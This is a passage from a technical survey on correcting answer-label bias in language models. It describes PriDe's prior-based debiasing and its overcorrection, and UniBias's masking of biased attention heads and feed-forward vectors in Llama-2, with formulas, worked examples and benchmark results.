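Ordinary permutation averaging would also choose Y, but would give it a probability of $(0.391 + 0.778)/2 = 0.585$ instead of 0.6. The distortion grows with the bias. If the prior for A were 0.9, the average for Y would be 0.537. This may partly explain why Zheng and colleagues found that averaging flattens a model's probabilities.

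### The procedure and its cost

The full algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw a random estimation set containing a share $\alpha$ of the test questions.
2. Run each of these questions in all $n$ rotations. Answer it by permutation averaging, and compute its own prior $\hat\pi_q$.
3. Average these priors to get a global prior $\hat\pi$.
4. Run every other question once, in its default order. Divide each label's probability by the global prior and choose the label with the highest result.

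*SATA-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of questions with several right answers, gives a four-option example of the last step, dividing the observed probabilities by the prior. If the prior is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each other label, observed probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 become scores of 1.25, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the model's top answer changes from A to B.

Dividing by a prior is the same as adding a fixed number to each label's logit. Since $P(d_i)$ is proportional to $e^{z_i}$,

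$$\frac{P(d_i)}{\hat\pi(d_i)} \propto e^{\,z_i - \log \hat\pi(d_i)}$$

If the prior is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, the correction adds 0.36 to A's logit and 1.20 to B's, which raises B's logit by 0.85 relative to A's in every question. A remains the answer only if its original logit was more than 0.85 above B's, which corresponds to a probability above 70%. An evaluator can compute these offsets once and reuse them while the prompt format stays the same.

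The estimation questions need $n$ passes each and the others need one, so the average cost per question is

$$\alpha n + (1 - \alpha) = 1 + \alpha(n-1)$$

With four options and 5% of the questions used for estimation, PriDe needs an average of 1.15 passes per question. A test of 1,000 questions would take 1,150 passes, compared with 4,000 for averaging over rotations and 24,000 for averaging over all orders.

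If a model returns only text, the evaluator has to estimate the label probabilities from repeated replies. A label that never appears in them gets an estimated probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the evaluator must replace the zero with a small positive value before taking logarithms.

### How a shared prior can overcorrect

A global prior can do harm when the true prior varies from question to question. Suppose half the questions in a two-option test have a prior of 0.9 for A, and the other half have no label bias, so their prior is 0.5. The average is 0.7, which is too low for the first half and too high for the second.

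If a question from the unbiased half has a belief of 0.6 in the option under A and 0.4 in the option under B, the model outputs those same probabilities and answers A. Dividing by the global prior gives $0.6/0.7 = 0.857$ and $0.4/0.3 = 1.333$, or 0.39 and 0.61 after rescaling. The correction therefore changes the answer to B, even though the belief in that option is lower.

It has also made the answer depend on the order of the options. If the options swap places, the model gives 0.4 to A and 0.6 to B, and the correction changes this to 0.22 and 0.78. The corrected answer is B again, but B now has the content that was under A. Before the correction, the model chose the same content in both orders.

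The biased half is instead corrected too little and keeps much of its bias, because dividing a true prior of 0.9 for A by an estimate of 0.7 leaves a preference equivalent to a prior of 0.79.

This matters more when the priors vary widely and many questions are close calls between options. An offset of 0.85 doesn't change the answer when one option leads by 3. It also does little harm if most of the affected questions have the average bias.

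### Results on twenty models

Zheng and colleagues tested PriDe on 20 models from 2023 and earlier, including several versions of llama, vicuna and falcon as well as gpt-3.5-turbo. The models whose size is known have between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The benchmarks were MMLU and ARC-Challenge, which have four options per question, and CommonsenseQA, which has five. For each PriDe setting, they averaged the results of five runs, each of which estimated the prior from a different random sample of questions.

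The table gives the average change in percentage points when the prompt contained no examples. "Rotation averaging" means permutation averaging over the $n$ rotations of every question.

| Method | Passes, four / five options | ARC-Challenge RStd | ARC-Challenge accuracy | CommonsenseQA RStd | CommonsenseQA accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriDe, 5% | 1.15 / 1.2 | −5.6 | +1.3 | −6.9 | +1.7 | +1.2 |
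| PriDe, 40% | 2.2 / 2.6 | −7.3 | +2.9 | −8.9 | +4.0 | +2.6 |
| PriDe, 80% | 3.4 / 4.2 | −8.5 | +4.9 | −10.7 | +6.6 | +4.1 |
| Rotation averaging | 4 / 5 | −8.6 | +5.7 | −11.2 | +7.9 | +4.9 |

With a 5% estimation set, PriDe achieved more than 60% of rotation averaging's reduction in RStd but less than a quarter of its accuracy gain. The pattern on MMLU was similar. Without the two 7B falcon models, which Zheng and colleagues suspect were undertrained because they score near chance, average RStd fell from 10.9 points to 4.7 with PriDe and to 3.8 with rotation averaging.

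PriDe compares more favourably with averaging when both use the same amount of compute. Zheng and colleagues also ran averaging on only part of each test, using either the rotations or, on the four-option benchmarks, all 24 orders. When compute was limited, PriDe reduced bias and raised accuracy more than either form of averaging. For example, 1.15 passes per question would allow rotation averaging on 5% of MMLU. If those questions improved as much as the others would, overall accuracy would rise by only about a quarter of a point, compared with 1.2 points for PriDe.

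Larger estimation sets appear to help mainly because more questions then receive full averaging. On MMLU, averaging 40% of the questions should by itself add about 2.0 of the 2.6 points gained. The questions corrected with the global prior would then gain about 1.1 points, almost the same as with a 5% set. Zheng and colleagues found that the estimated priors were stable for estimation sets between 2% and 20%. Little of the added benefit seems to come from a better prior, although *RBCorr* describes PriDe as a method whose extra computation grows with how well it corrects.

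If an evaluator can run a few more passes, Zheng and colleagues suggest combining PriDe with averaging over two or three random rotations of the options. They estimate the prior on 5% of the questions, average over the rotations for some of the others, and divide the model's probabilities on the rest by the prior. This worked better than averaging over two or three rotations alone.

PriDe's effect varies widely between models, which the averages don't show. On MMLU, PriDe with a 5% set cut the RStd of llama-65B from 8.3 to 1.9 points and that of falcon-inst-40B from 12.4 to 1.7. The reduction was much smaller for the chat versions of llama-2, with the 70B model falling from 12.8 to 9.0.

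Chat models give more extreme probabilities, which may be part of the reason. Averaging priors as probabilities understates strong preferences. For instance, if the prior for A is 0.99 on one question and 0.5 on another, the average is 0.745, whereas averaging their logits gives a prior of 0.91. Zheng and colleagues also found that their estimated priors usually correlated strongly with the recall for each label, but the two could differ in size. They suspect this is related to how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

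PriDe sometimes increased the measured bias of models that had little to begin with. The RStd of llama-2-70B rose from 4.1 to 5.7 points on MMLU and from 2.3 to 5.2 on ARC-Challenge, though its accuracy improved slightly on both. Such low starting values leave little room for improvement. ARC-Challenge has roughly 290 questions per label, so chance alone would produce an RStd of about 2 points at 80% accuracy. Evaluators should therefore check that a model has a clear label preference before removing it.

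### Which answers change

Because the offset is fixed, PriDe can change an answer only when the leading labels have similar probabilities. The results match this. On MMLU, PriDe changed 4.0% of gpt-3.5-turbo's answers. Before the correction, the model had given these answers an average probability of 0.46, compared with 0.86 for all its answers. In about 95% of these cases, the new answer was the model's original second choice.

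PriDe changed far more answers in weaker models. It changed 11.8% of answers for llama-30B, 37.2% for llama-2-7B and 50.0% for falcon-7B, whose probabilities were almost even across the labels.

Only 31% of the changes in llama-30B's answers corrected an error, while 43% replaced one wrong answer with another and 25% made a correct answer wrong. The net gain in accuracy was about 0.7 points. Corrections outnumbered new errors in all 20 models, but often by a small margin.

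Rotation averaging changed 24.6% of llama-30B's answers. Of these changes, 41% corrected a wrong answer and 24% replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, which raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points. It also changed confident answers more often, and the answers it changed in gpt-3.5-turbo had an average original probability of 0.63.

This explains much of the difference in accuracy between the two methods. Averaging runs the model on each question with its options in several orders, so it can reveal when a confident answer came from an effect specific to that question. PriDe runs the model only once on most questions, so it cannot detect such effects.

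PriDe changed the model's confidence much less than averaging did. It lowered the average probability of gpt-3.5-turbo's top answer only from 0.860 to 0.857. An evaluator who needs to know how sure a model is may therefore prefer PriDe to averaging.

### Using a prior on other subjects and prompts

An evaluator could avoid the small amount of computation needed to estimate a prior by reusing one from an earlier test. Zheng and colleagues tried this with five sets of questions: the four subject groups of MMLU (science and technology, social science, humanities and other) and ARC-Challenge. They estimated the prior on 5% of one set and applied it to each of the others.

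On average across the 20 models, the borrowed priors still reduced selection bias reasonably well. Accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the sets were very different, such as when a prior from the humanities or science and technology questions was applied to ARC-Challenge. Zheng and colleagues recommend re-estimating the prior if the subject matter is likely to change. All five sets are four-option exam questions with the same prompt format, so the experiment doesn't test transfer to a different kind of task.

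The prompt can affect label bias as much as the subject does. Adding five solved examples reduced the average RStd on MMLU from 12.4 to 9.4 points before any correction, but it made some models more biased. On ARC-Challenge, llama-7B's RStd rose from 9.9 to 18.8 points. Examples can also reverse a model's preference for a label, so a prior estimated without them could shift answers in the wrong direction when the prompt includes them.

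PriDe still worked when Zheng and colleagues estimated the prior with the examples in place, though the benefit was smaller. With a 5% estimation set, accuracy rose by 0.7 points on MMLU and ARC-Challenge and by 1.1 on CommonsenseQA. RStd on ARC-Challenge fell by 3.7 points on average, but rose for several models, including llama-65B (from 2.1 to 4.0). Transfer between subjects was also slightly worse than without examples. Each subject used its own set of examples for all its questions, so the bias could change from one subject to the next.

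### Less bias, but as many unstable answers

Later tests confirm that PriDe reduces a model's overall lean towards certain letters, but show that it does little to stop individual answers from changing when the options are reordered.

Ok and colleagues tested PriDe on 41 open checkpoints, again using 5% of each benchmark to estimate the prior. On benchmarks with at least three options, it narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst placement of the correct answer from 16.7 to 9.6 points. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points. Yet the flip rate, the share of questions whose answer changes when the options rotate, barely changed.

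The total barely changed because PriDe stopped 3.5% of questions from flipping but caused another 2.7% to start flipping, as in the example of overcorrection. Combining each order with its reversal stopped 15.9% from flipping and caused only 0.9% to start.

PriDe did change where the unstable answers landed. Among questions that originally flipped, the share of answers on the letter with the highest estimated prior fell from 34.9% to 22.8%, close to an even share on these benchmarks. A model therefore gains much less when the correct answer is under a letter it favours. This does not help a leaderboard much, because the share of model pairs whose ranking depended on the rotation stayed at 15.4%. Combining two orders, one the reverse of the other, reduced that share to 10.6%.

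The estimated prior measures a real preference. As a control, Ok and colleagues divided the model's probabilities by the same prior values, but assigned to the wrong letters. This increased the model's bias toward certain letters and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, whereas the correct assignment raised accuracy by 0.5 points. In four-option tests, the letters with higher priors usually also received the unstable answers.

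They also added artificial preferences of known shape to the models' MMLU logits, including a preference for A alone, one that alternated between letters, and one for the outer letters over the inner ones. After re-estimating the prior, PriDe largely removed all of them. It therefore works well when the bias is the same offset on every question.

The natural bias must be more complicated. Under PriDe's model, dividing by each question's exact prior would leave only the belief, which is the same in every order, so no answer would flip, but many still do. Ok and colleagues do not determine how much of this comes from priors that differ between questions, from errors in the estimate, or from beliefs that change with the order. Estimation error is probably not the main cause, because larger estimation sets improved the results only a little in the original experiments.

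In *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion. They tested three small models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Phi-2 and Llama3.2-3B, on questions about science, medicine and telecommunications with two to eight options. They used RStd and their own permutation bias metric, which is the variance of an option's probability across orders, averaged over the options. This metric also captures changes too small to alter the answer.

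In tests by Guda and colleagues, PriDe reduced RStd by an average of 24%, more than any of the three other methods they tried, and increased accuracy with the options in their original order by a relative 42%. But the permutation bias metric nearly tripled. They attribute such inconsistency to using the same correction for every order.

The unbiased question above shows how this can happen. The model gives one option 0.6 in both orders, so the variance is zero. Dividing by the global prior changes this to 0.39 in one order and 0.78 in the other, a change that RStd does not capture.

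The average improvements also hide clear failures. Phi-2's RStd rose on three of the four datasets, and its accuracy fell slightly on all three. On ARC-Challenge, its RStd rose from 22.1 to 27.7 points and its permutation bias metric rose more than fivefold. A few large gains can make a relative average across models and datasets look good, so the 42% is a poor guide to what PriDe would do for a particular model.

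The tests by Ok and colleagues are the stronger evidence of how PriDe typically performs because they cover many more models and benchmarks. But in both studies, PriDe reduced the average imbalance between labels without making answers more consistent.

### Partial and combined corrections

Removing only part of the prior, which also helps with unbalanced batches, can limit overcorrection here while keeping most of the benefit. Ok and colleagues divided by the square root of the prior, which halves each offset. Across all their benchmarks, including those with two options, this raised accuracy by 0.40 points, compared with 0.47 for the full correction. It reduced the uneven distribution of unstable answers by about 27%, compared with 36%.

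Using rotated questions may matter more than the exact formula for the prior. Ok and colleagues also tested a variant of batch calibration that took the ordinary mean of each label's probabilities over all rotations of the estimation questions. It narrowed the placement gap to 8.2 points, slightly further than PriDe, and raised accuracy by the same amount. In the two-option example above, this mean is 0.693, close to the true prior of 0.7. Rotation also removes the main weakness of batch calibration, because it puts the correct answers under every label equally often.

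PriDe combines well with averaging because the two address different problems. When Ok and colleagues applied PriDe first and then combined each order with its reversal, the placement gap fell to 5.3 points, compared with 8.2 for reversal alone. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points, almost all of which came from reversal. The combination needs two passes per question, and with it the models gave the same wrong answer in every rotation 6.6 percentage points more often.

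### Priors that vary by question

PriDe's formula already gives a separate prior for every question in the estimation set. Using these priors everywhere would avoid the mismatch, but each one takes $n$ passes. An evaluator who has already paid for those passes can recover the belief directly by taking the geometric mean by option instead of by label:

$$\hat b_q(o_j) = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_I \log P_I(\text{label of } o_j \text{ in order } I)\right)$$

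The derivation is the same with the two factors swapped. Each option appears under every label once, so the prior adds the same constant to every option's average log-probability, and softmax removes it. In the first example, option X has probabilities of 0.609 and 0.222, and option Y has 0.391 and 0.778. Their geometric means, rescaled to sum to 1, are exactly 0.4 and 0.6. This method uses no global prior, so the third assumption is unnecessary, but it also loses the computational savings that motivated PriDe.

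A cheaper approach would have to predict each question's prior from a single pass. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) does this for a different bias, a tendency to choose the more popular option whatever its label. It uses the same decomposition as PriDe, with a prior over options instead of labels:

$$p_i \propto \pi_i\,\phi_i, \qquad \phi_i \propto \frac{p_i}{\pi_i}$$

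where $\pi_i$ rises with the popularity of option $i$ and $\phi_i$ is the belief without that influence. To set the strength of the prior, the method fits a small regression on a calibration set. The regression predicts how much more popular the model's choice is than the correct answer. The prior also becomes sharper when one or two options are much more popular than the others. Each new question then needs only one pass, but unlike PriDe, the method needs correct answers for the calibration set.

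PriDe cannot detect this bias. An option's popularity stays with its content when the options are permuted, so the decomposition includes it in the belief, and it cancels out of the estimated prior. Permutation averaging has the same limitation.

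## UniBias: finding and masking biased attention heads and feed-forward vectors

PriDe and the calibration methods before it adjust a model's output probabilities. *UniBias* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2024; not the group that proposed batch calibration) instead identifies the attention heads and feed-forward vectors that produce label bias and masks them while the model runs. This requires access to the model's internal computations, so the method suits open models but not commercial ones that return only text or probabilities.

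### How a model's parts add up to a score

Llama-2 7B, the open model that Zhou and colleagues studied most closely, has 32 layers. It represents each token of the prompt as a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer in turn adds to that vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Because the layers only add to it, the final vector is the sum of the contributions of all the model's parts.

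Attention heads carry information from one token to another. For the token at hand, a head gives each token up to that point a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and combines their vectors in those proportions. If $X$ holds the vectors of all the tokens, the output of head $j$ is

$$A_j\, X\, W_V^{j}\, W_O^{j}$$

where $A_j$ contains the attention weights, which depend on the prompt. The matrices $W_V^{j}$ and $W_O^{j}$ stay fixed after training. Each layer of Llama-2 7B has 32 heads, and the layer's attention output is their sum.

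A feed-forward layer processes each token separately. One can write its output as a weighted sum of value vectors $v_i$, which are also fixed after training:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

The coefficient $m_i$ depends on how closely the token's current vector $x$ matches a key vector $k_i$, and $f$ is a simple nonlinear function. The prompt therefore affects how much of each value vector the layer adds, but not the value vector itself. Llama-2 7B has 11,008 value vectors in each layer.

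The model computes the logit of each token $t$ in the vocabulary as the dot product of the final vector with that token's own vector $e_t$. The logit lens applies this step to an intermediate result. If a component adds the vector $u$ to the residual stream, then $u \cdot e_A$ estimates how much it adds to the logit of the label A. If a head's estimates are 1.2 for A and 0.2 for B, it raises A by one logit relative to B, which multiplies the odds of A against B by about 2.7.

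The estimate is least certain for components far from the output. The final step is designed for vectors in the form that the last layer produces, and earlier layers may represent the same information differently. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes this drift and reports that the logit lens gave implausible predictions for the open models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. A component may also influence the answer by changing what later layers compute, and its own label scores do not include that effect.

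### Biased components in Llama-2 7B

Zhou and colleagues traced three kinds of bias to particular components. They began with common token bias, the model's general preference for certain label words. This preference doesn't depend on the input, so they looked for it in the value vectors, which are the same for every prompt. They applied the logit lens to every value vector, kept those with a label word among the ten highest-scoring tokens, and added up the scores for each label.

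The total was higher for "positive" than for "negative", and the model, given no examples, also labelled more film reviews "positive". The gaps in both totals and predictions were larger for "good" and "bad", and both gaps favoured "disappointed" over "satisfied". This evidence is suggestive, but it rests on three pairs of words. The totals also leave out the coefficients, so a value vector that is almost never active counts as much as one that is always active.

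UniBias then examined recency bias by comparing two attention heads in the same layer on 40 test reviews, with one positive and one negative review as examples. Head 29 of layer 16 gave much more attention to the last example regardless of the test review, even when the examples were reversed. Its output raised the logit of that example's label.

Head 19 of the same layer gave the two examples almost equal attention on average, but for a particular review it usually gave more attention to the example with the matching label. Choosing the label of the example that received more attention from this head would have classified 35 of the 40 reviews correctly. UniBias is based on this difference between the two heads. A component is biased if it favours the same label regardless of the input, but it may be useful if the label it favours changes with the input.

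To study selection bias, the UniBias paper used 12 ARC-Challenge questions for each correct letter and no examples in the prompt. The value vectors favoured the label A. One attention head also favoured the first option, even when the correct answer was elsewhere or the options changed places. Since A normally comes first, both effects raised its probability.

These effects correspond to token bias and position bias, which acted in the same direction in Llama-2 7B. Zheng and colleagues suspected that the two partly offset each other in the 13B version. If so, masking only one could make the overall preference stronger.

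*Anchored Answers* (2024) found similar components in GPT-2, a much older model that consistently chose A regardless of which option was correct. It also used the logit lens, and identified value vectors that favoured A and attention heads that gave more weight to A's position than to the correct option's. It corrects the bias by rewriting the value vectors, whereas UniBias switches such vectors off.

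### Three criteria for a biased component

UniBias looks for components that are related to the labels, skewed towards some of them, and nearly constant across inputs. Zhou and colleagues measure these properties on $p$ inputs from the task, without using the correct answers.

Take a value vector $v$, and let $g_j = v \cdot e_{d_j}$ be its score for label $d_j$ under the logit lens. If a label has several tokens, the method uses only the first. Let $m^{(1)}, \dots, m^{(p)}$ be the vector's coefficients on the $p$ inputs, with mean $\mu(m)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(m)$. UniBias treats the vector as biased if it passes three thresholds:

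$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j > \theta_1 \qquad \text{(relatedness)}$$

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left(g_j - \bar g\right) > \theta_2 \qquad \text{(skew)}$$

$$\frac{\sigma(m)}{\mu(m)} < \theta_3 \qquad \text{(low variance)}$$

Here $\bar g$ is the mean of the $n$ label scores. The low-variance criterion uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the coefficients divided by their mean. The published formulas also average relatedness and skew over the inputs, but this makes no difference for a value vector, because its label scores are the same for every input.

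The skew formula cannot work as printed. Deviations from a mean always add up to zero, so the left-hand side is zero for every vector, however uneven its scores are. With a positive threshold, no vector would count as biased, and with a negative one, every vector would meet the criterion. Zhou and colleagues probably meant absolute or squared deviations, but these two measures lead to different thresholds and may select different components. Anyone reimplementing the method would need to check the released code to see which one it uses.

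The relatedness criterion adds up the label scores, so a vector that strongly raises A and lowers B, with scores of 3, −3, 0 and 0, would count as unrelated to the labels. If the mean coefficient is negative, the ratio in the low-variance criterion is also negative and passes any positive threshold, no matter how much the coefficients vary. This can happen in Llama-2 because its feed-forward layers multiply two terms to get each coefficient. An implementation would need to use the absolute value of the mean to avoid this.

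Attention heads have no fixed value vector, so UniBias applies the logit lens to a head's output at the last token before the answer. The criteria are the same, except that the label scores now depend on the input, and low variance means that they change little from one input to another.

### Two value vectors compared

Suppose a value vector has label scores of 3.0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 for A to D, and coefficients of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 on three inputs. The scores add up to 4.2, so the vector is clearly related to the labels. Their mean is 1.05, and the deviations from it are 1.95, −0.55, −0.65 and −0.75. The average absolute deviation is 0.975, which shows a strong skew towards A.

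The coefficients have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.08, so the coefficient of variation is 0.04. The vector adds between 5.7 and 6.3 to A's logit on every input, far more than it adds to the other labels. With reasonable thresholds, UniBias masks the vector.

If the same vector instead has coefficients of 0.1, 4.0 and 0.2, it adds 12 to A's logit on the second input and almost nothing on the other two. The mean coefficient is 1.43 and the standard deviation is 1.82, which gives a coefficient of variation of 1.27. UniBias keeps this vector because the second question may contain real evidence for A.

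A high-variance vector may also carry a bias that appears only on certain questions. If the vector became active whenever the first option was unusually long, it would favour A for a bad reason. It would still escape masking, because the criterion cannot distinguish useful variation from an intermittent bias.

### Searching for thresholds

The thresholds determine which components UniBias masks, and Zhou and colleagues choose them by grid search, which means trying every combination from a list of candidate values. The procedure runs as follows:

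1. Run the model on a small set of inputs from the task, using the same prompt as in the test, and record the coefficients of the value vectors and the outputs of the heads.
2. For each combination of thresholds, list the components that meet all three criteria.
3. Mask the components on each distinct list and run the model on a support set of 20 examples per class.
4. Average the label logits over the support set, and keep the list that makes these averages most nearly equal.
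5. Answer the test questions with the chosen components masked.

If $\bar z(t)$ is the vector of average label logits under the threshold combination $t$, the search selects

$$t^* = \arg\min_t\, \mathrm{Bias}(\bar z(t))$$

The printed skew formula is also a problem here. If "Bias" means the same function as before, it is zero for every combination and can't be used to choose between them. The search would work as intended with absolute deviations.

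Masking sets a value vector's coefficient or an attention head's output to zero. It doesn't change the model's parameters, so an evaluator can remove the mask at any time.

The search takes less computation than the number of threshold combinations suggests, because many combinations select the same components. On SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, 80 combinations of thresholds for the value vectors produced only four different sets of vectors. Testing four sets on 40 support examples takes 160 passes through the model. Afterwards, each test question needs a single pass, as it does without any correction. However, the search is specific to a prompt, and Zhou and colleagues repeat it when they change the examples in the prompt.

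The search uses the correct labels only to draw the same number of examples from each class, not to check whether the answers are right. It relies on the assumption that an unbiased model would score the labels equally on average. Batch calibration relies on the same assumption about average probabilities, but UniBias uses the average only to decide which heads and vectors to mask.

### When masking is the same as a fixed offset

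If a component adds the same amounts to the final label logits on every input, masking it is equivalent to dividing the label probabilities by a prior, even though masking happens inside the model and the division happens at the end.

Write the logit of label $d_i$ as $z_i = r_i + b_i$, where $b_i$ is the constant contribution of the biased component and $r_i$ comes from everything else. Masking the component leaves only $r_i$, so

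$$P_{\text{masked}}(d_i) \propto e^{z_i - b_i} \propto \frac{P(d_i)}{\pi(d_i)}, \qquad \pi(d_i) = \frac{e^{b_i}}{\sum_j e^{b_j}}$$

For example, a component that always adds 1.0 to A's logit and nothing to the other three acts like a label prior of 47.5% for A and 17.5% for each other label. Dividing by that prior gives the same answers as masking the component.

PriDe would detect such a contribution from the output alone. It would also include small constant contributions that masking leaves in place because the components producing them fail one of UniBias's thresholds. Access to the model's internals therefore offers no advantage in accuracy when the preference is truly constant.

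The masked vector in the worked example is close to this case. It raises A over B by 4.75, 5.0 and 5.25 logits on the three inputs. Subtracting a fixed offset of 5.0 would match masking to within 0.25 logits, so the two corrections could choose differently between A and B only when those labels were within 0.25 logits of each other after correction. UniBias selects components of this kind because its low-variance criterion rejects those whose contribution varies much between inputs.

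Masking can still have effects that a fixed offset cannot reproduce. A component in layer 16, counting from zero, feeds into the 15 layers above it. Its output may affect which tokens later heads attend to, and later feed-forward layers may turn a constant input into different outputs for different questions. Removing the component changes both effects. The model also rescales the final vector before computing the logits, so even a constant addition in the last layer changes the logits slightly differently for each input.

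A biased head may also favour a different label when the prompt changes. Head 29 of layer 16, for instance, favours the label of the last example. A prior estimated on a prompt that ends with a positive review would correct in the wrong direction if the next prompt ended with a negative one, but masking the head would help in both cases. Masking could therefore be useful for systems that select new examples for every query.

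With two labels, a fixed offset cannot reorder the inputs, so comparing rankings with and without masking would test what masking adds beyond an offset. If the masked model ranks positive reviews above negative ones more reliably than the original model does, the gain must come from later layers or input-dependent effects. Zhou and colleagues report accuracy, which can improve through either a better ranking or a better threshold.

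### Results on twelve datasets

The main experiments used Llama-2 7B and 13B with one example per class in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues repeated each test five times with different examples and compared UniBias with contextual, domain-context and prototypical calibration. They gave prototypical calibration 200 training examples per class to fit its clusters, ten times as many as UniBias had in its support set.

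The table gives mean accuracy in percent. "Calibration" is the highest result of the three calibration methods on that dataset.

| Dataset and task | 7B, uncorrected | 7B, calibration | 7B, UniBias | 13B, uncorrected | 13B, calibration | 13B, UniBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews | 87.22 | 94.15 | 94.54 | 93.90 | 95.37 | 95.46 |
| MR, film reviews | 89.37 | 92.35 | 92.19 | 90.10 | 93.20 | 92.23 |
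| CR, customer reviews | 91.54 | 92.61 | 92.61 | 91.01 | 92.23 | 92.34 |
| SST-5, reviews in five grades | 46.97 | 55.41 | 53.79 | 51.03 | 53.63 | 51.80 |
| AG News, news topics | 85.59 | 89.08 | 88.29 | 89.14 | 89.34 | 88.68 |
| TREC, question types | 72.92 | 77.16 | 80.80 | 74.70 | 83.80 | 81.25 |
| MNLI, entailment | 53.83 | 53.36 | 54.97 | 62.43 | 63.89 | 64.65 |
| RTE, entailment | 66.21 | 65.49 | 67.65 | 76.10 | 75.31 | 78.23 |
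| WiC, word meaning | 50.00 | 57.11 | 53.71 | 54.48 | 55.67 | 57.93 |
| COPA, cause or effect | 67.60 | 67.80 | 69.00 | 67.50 | 76.80 | 83.20 |
| ARC-Challenge, science | 51.90 | 53.10 | 53.10 | 66.54 | 64.88 | 66.81 |
| MMLU, many subjects | 41.73 | 43.72 | 44.83 | 53.53 | 51.81 | 53.55 |

UniBias raised the average from 67.07% to 70.46% for the 7B model and from 72.54% to 75.51% for the 13B model. The best single calibration method was domain-context calibration for the 7B model (68.70%) and contextual calibration for the 13B model (73.06%). Choosing the best of the three calibration methods for each dataset, which requires labelled test data, would give averages of 70.11% and 74.66%, still slightly below UniBias.

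With the 7B model, at least one calibration method scored higher than UniBias on WiC, AG News, MR and SST-5, and UniBias tied for first on CR and ARC-Challenge. With the 13B model, UniBias was not the best method on AG News, MR, SST-5 or TREC, and on AG News it scored about half a point below the uncorrected model.

Much of the 13B model's gain came from COPA, a test of choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event. Accuracy on COPA rose by 15.7 points, but the test has only 100 questions, and the uncorrected accuracy had a standard deviation of 10.4 points across the five runs. Without COPA, the average gain falls from 2.97 to 1.82 points.

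On the four-option benchmarks, UniBias raised the smaller model's accuracy by 1.20 points on ARC-Challenge and 3.10 on MMLU. Contextual calibration matched UniBias on ARC-Challenge and came within about a point of it on MMLU. For the 13B model, UniBias's gains shrank to 0.27 points on ARC-Challenge and 0.02 on MMLU, where five runs of 2,000 questions produced two more correct answers in 10,000.

The calibration methods did worse on these questions. All three lowered the 13B model's accuracy on both benchmarks, by 1.7 to 8.0 points. Prototypical calibration also lowered the 7B model's accuracy by 11.5 points on ARC-Challenge and 7.6 on MMLU. For the 13B model, the main advantage of UniBias on multiple-choice tests was that it did not reduce accuracy.

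It is harder to tell how much selection bias remained, because Zhou and colleagues did not measure the spread of recall across letters or how often answers changed when the options moved. Accuracy alone does not show whether the 13B model had little preference left to remove on MMLU or kept a preference that the method missed. The low-variance criterion targets the constant part of the bias, and PriDe's results show that removing that part can leave most unstable answers unstable.

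Zhou and colleagues tested COPA, SST-2 and MMLU with zero, one, two and four examples per class, and UniBias outperformed the calibration methods each time. It also outperformed them on the older models GPT-J and GPT2-XL. The largest gain they mention is more than 20% on SST-2 with GPT2-XL, a weak model whose uncorrected predictions left much more room for improvement.

### Sensitivity to the prompt

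UniBias aims to raise average accuracy and to make results depend less on the wording of a prompt and the choice of examples. Using Llama-2 7B, Zhou and colleagues varied the examples and the prompt format on SST-2 and the order of the examples on AG News. The formats included different headings and label words, such as "good" and "bad" in place of "positive" and "negative". Accuracy varied by 8% to 26% without correction, depending on what they changed, and by less than 4% in every case with UniBias.

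UniBias also reduced variation across sets of examples in some of the main experiments. For the 7B model, the standard deviation fell from 6.0 to 0.6 points on SST-2 and from 12.4 to 3.2 on TREC. Part of this improvement is possible without masking. Domain-context calibration reduced the standard deviation on SST-2 to 1.2, and contextual calibration matched UniBias on TREC. For the 13B model on MNLI, UniBias increased the standard deviation from 1.5 to 2.7.

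None of these tests reordered the options within a multiple-choice question. A model whose accuracy no longer depends on which examples are in the prompt may still change its answer when the correct option moves from B to D.

### Heads, value vectors and the eight shared heads

To see which kind of component mattered more, Zhou and colleagues masked value vectors and attention heads separately in the 7B model. Masking only value vectors raised average accuracy across the 12 datasets by 1.3 points, and masking only heads raised it by 2.6. Masking both raised it by 3.4 points, less than the 3.9-point sum of the separate gains, so the two corrections seem to overlap.

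Masking both attention heads and feed-forward value vectors usually worked best, although masking heads alone did better on MR and masking value vectors alone did better on COPA. Neither kind of masking helped on every dataset by itself. Masking heads alone lowered accuracy on MNLI by a point, and masking value vectors alone made almost no difference on SST-5, TREC or ARC-Challenge.

On multiple-choice questions, nearly all the benefit came from the heads:

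| Components masked | ARC-Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.90 | 41.73 |
| Value vectors only | 51.92 | 42.62 |
| Heads only | 53.00 | 44.67 |
| Both | 53.10 | 44.83 |

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a separate study of how models answer such questions, fits this result. It found that feed-forward layers raised the logits of all the answer letters together, while attention heads made one letter score higher than another. Only one to four of the 32 heads in a layer had a noticeable effect on any letter, and some mainly affected one particular letter. A small number of heads is therefore a plausible target for correcting label bias, but removing them is risky because the model needs the heads that distinguish between letters to answer correctly.

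When Zhou and colleagues repeated the search, it often selected the same components. It chose several more than once across five sets of examples for one dataset. ARC-Challenge and MMLU also had some components in common, as did tasks of different kinds. Zhou and colleagues therefore tried masking the same eight attention heads in Llama-2 7B on several tasks, without a separate search for each. These included head 29 of layer 16, which, in the recency bias experiment, favoured the last example.

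Masking a fixed list of heads worked much better than no correction, but not as well as the full method. It adds no computation at test time and needs no support set, so it would suit anyone using that exact model. But the head numbers don't carry over to other models, and even a retrained version of the same model would need its own list.

### How many examples the search needs

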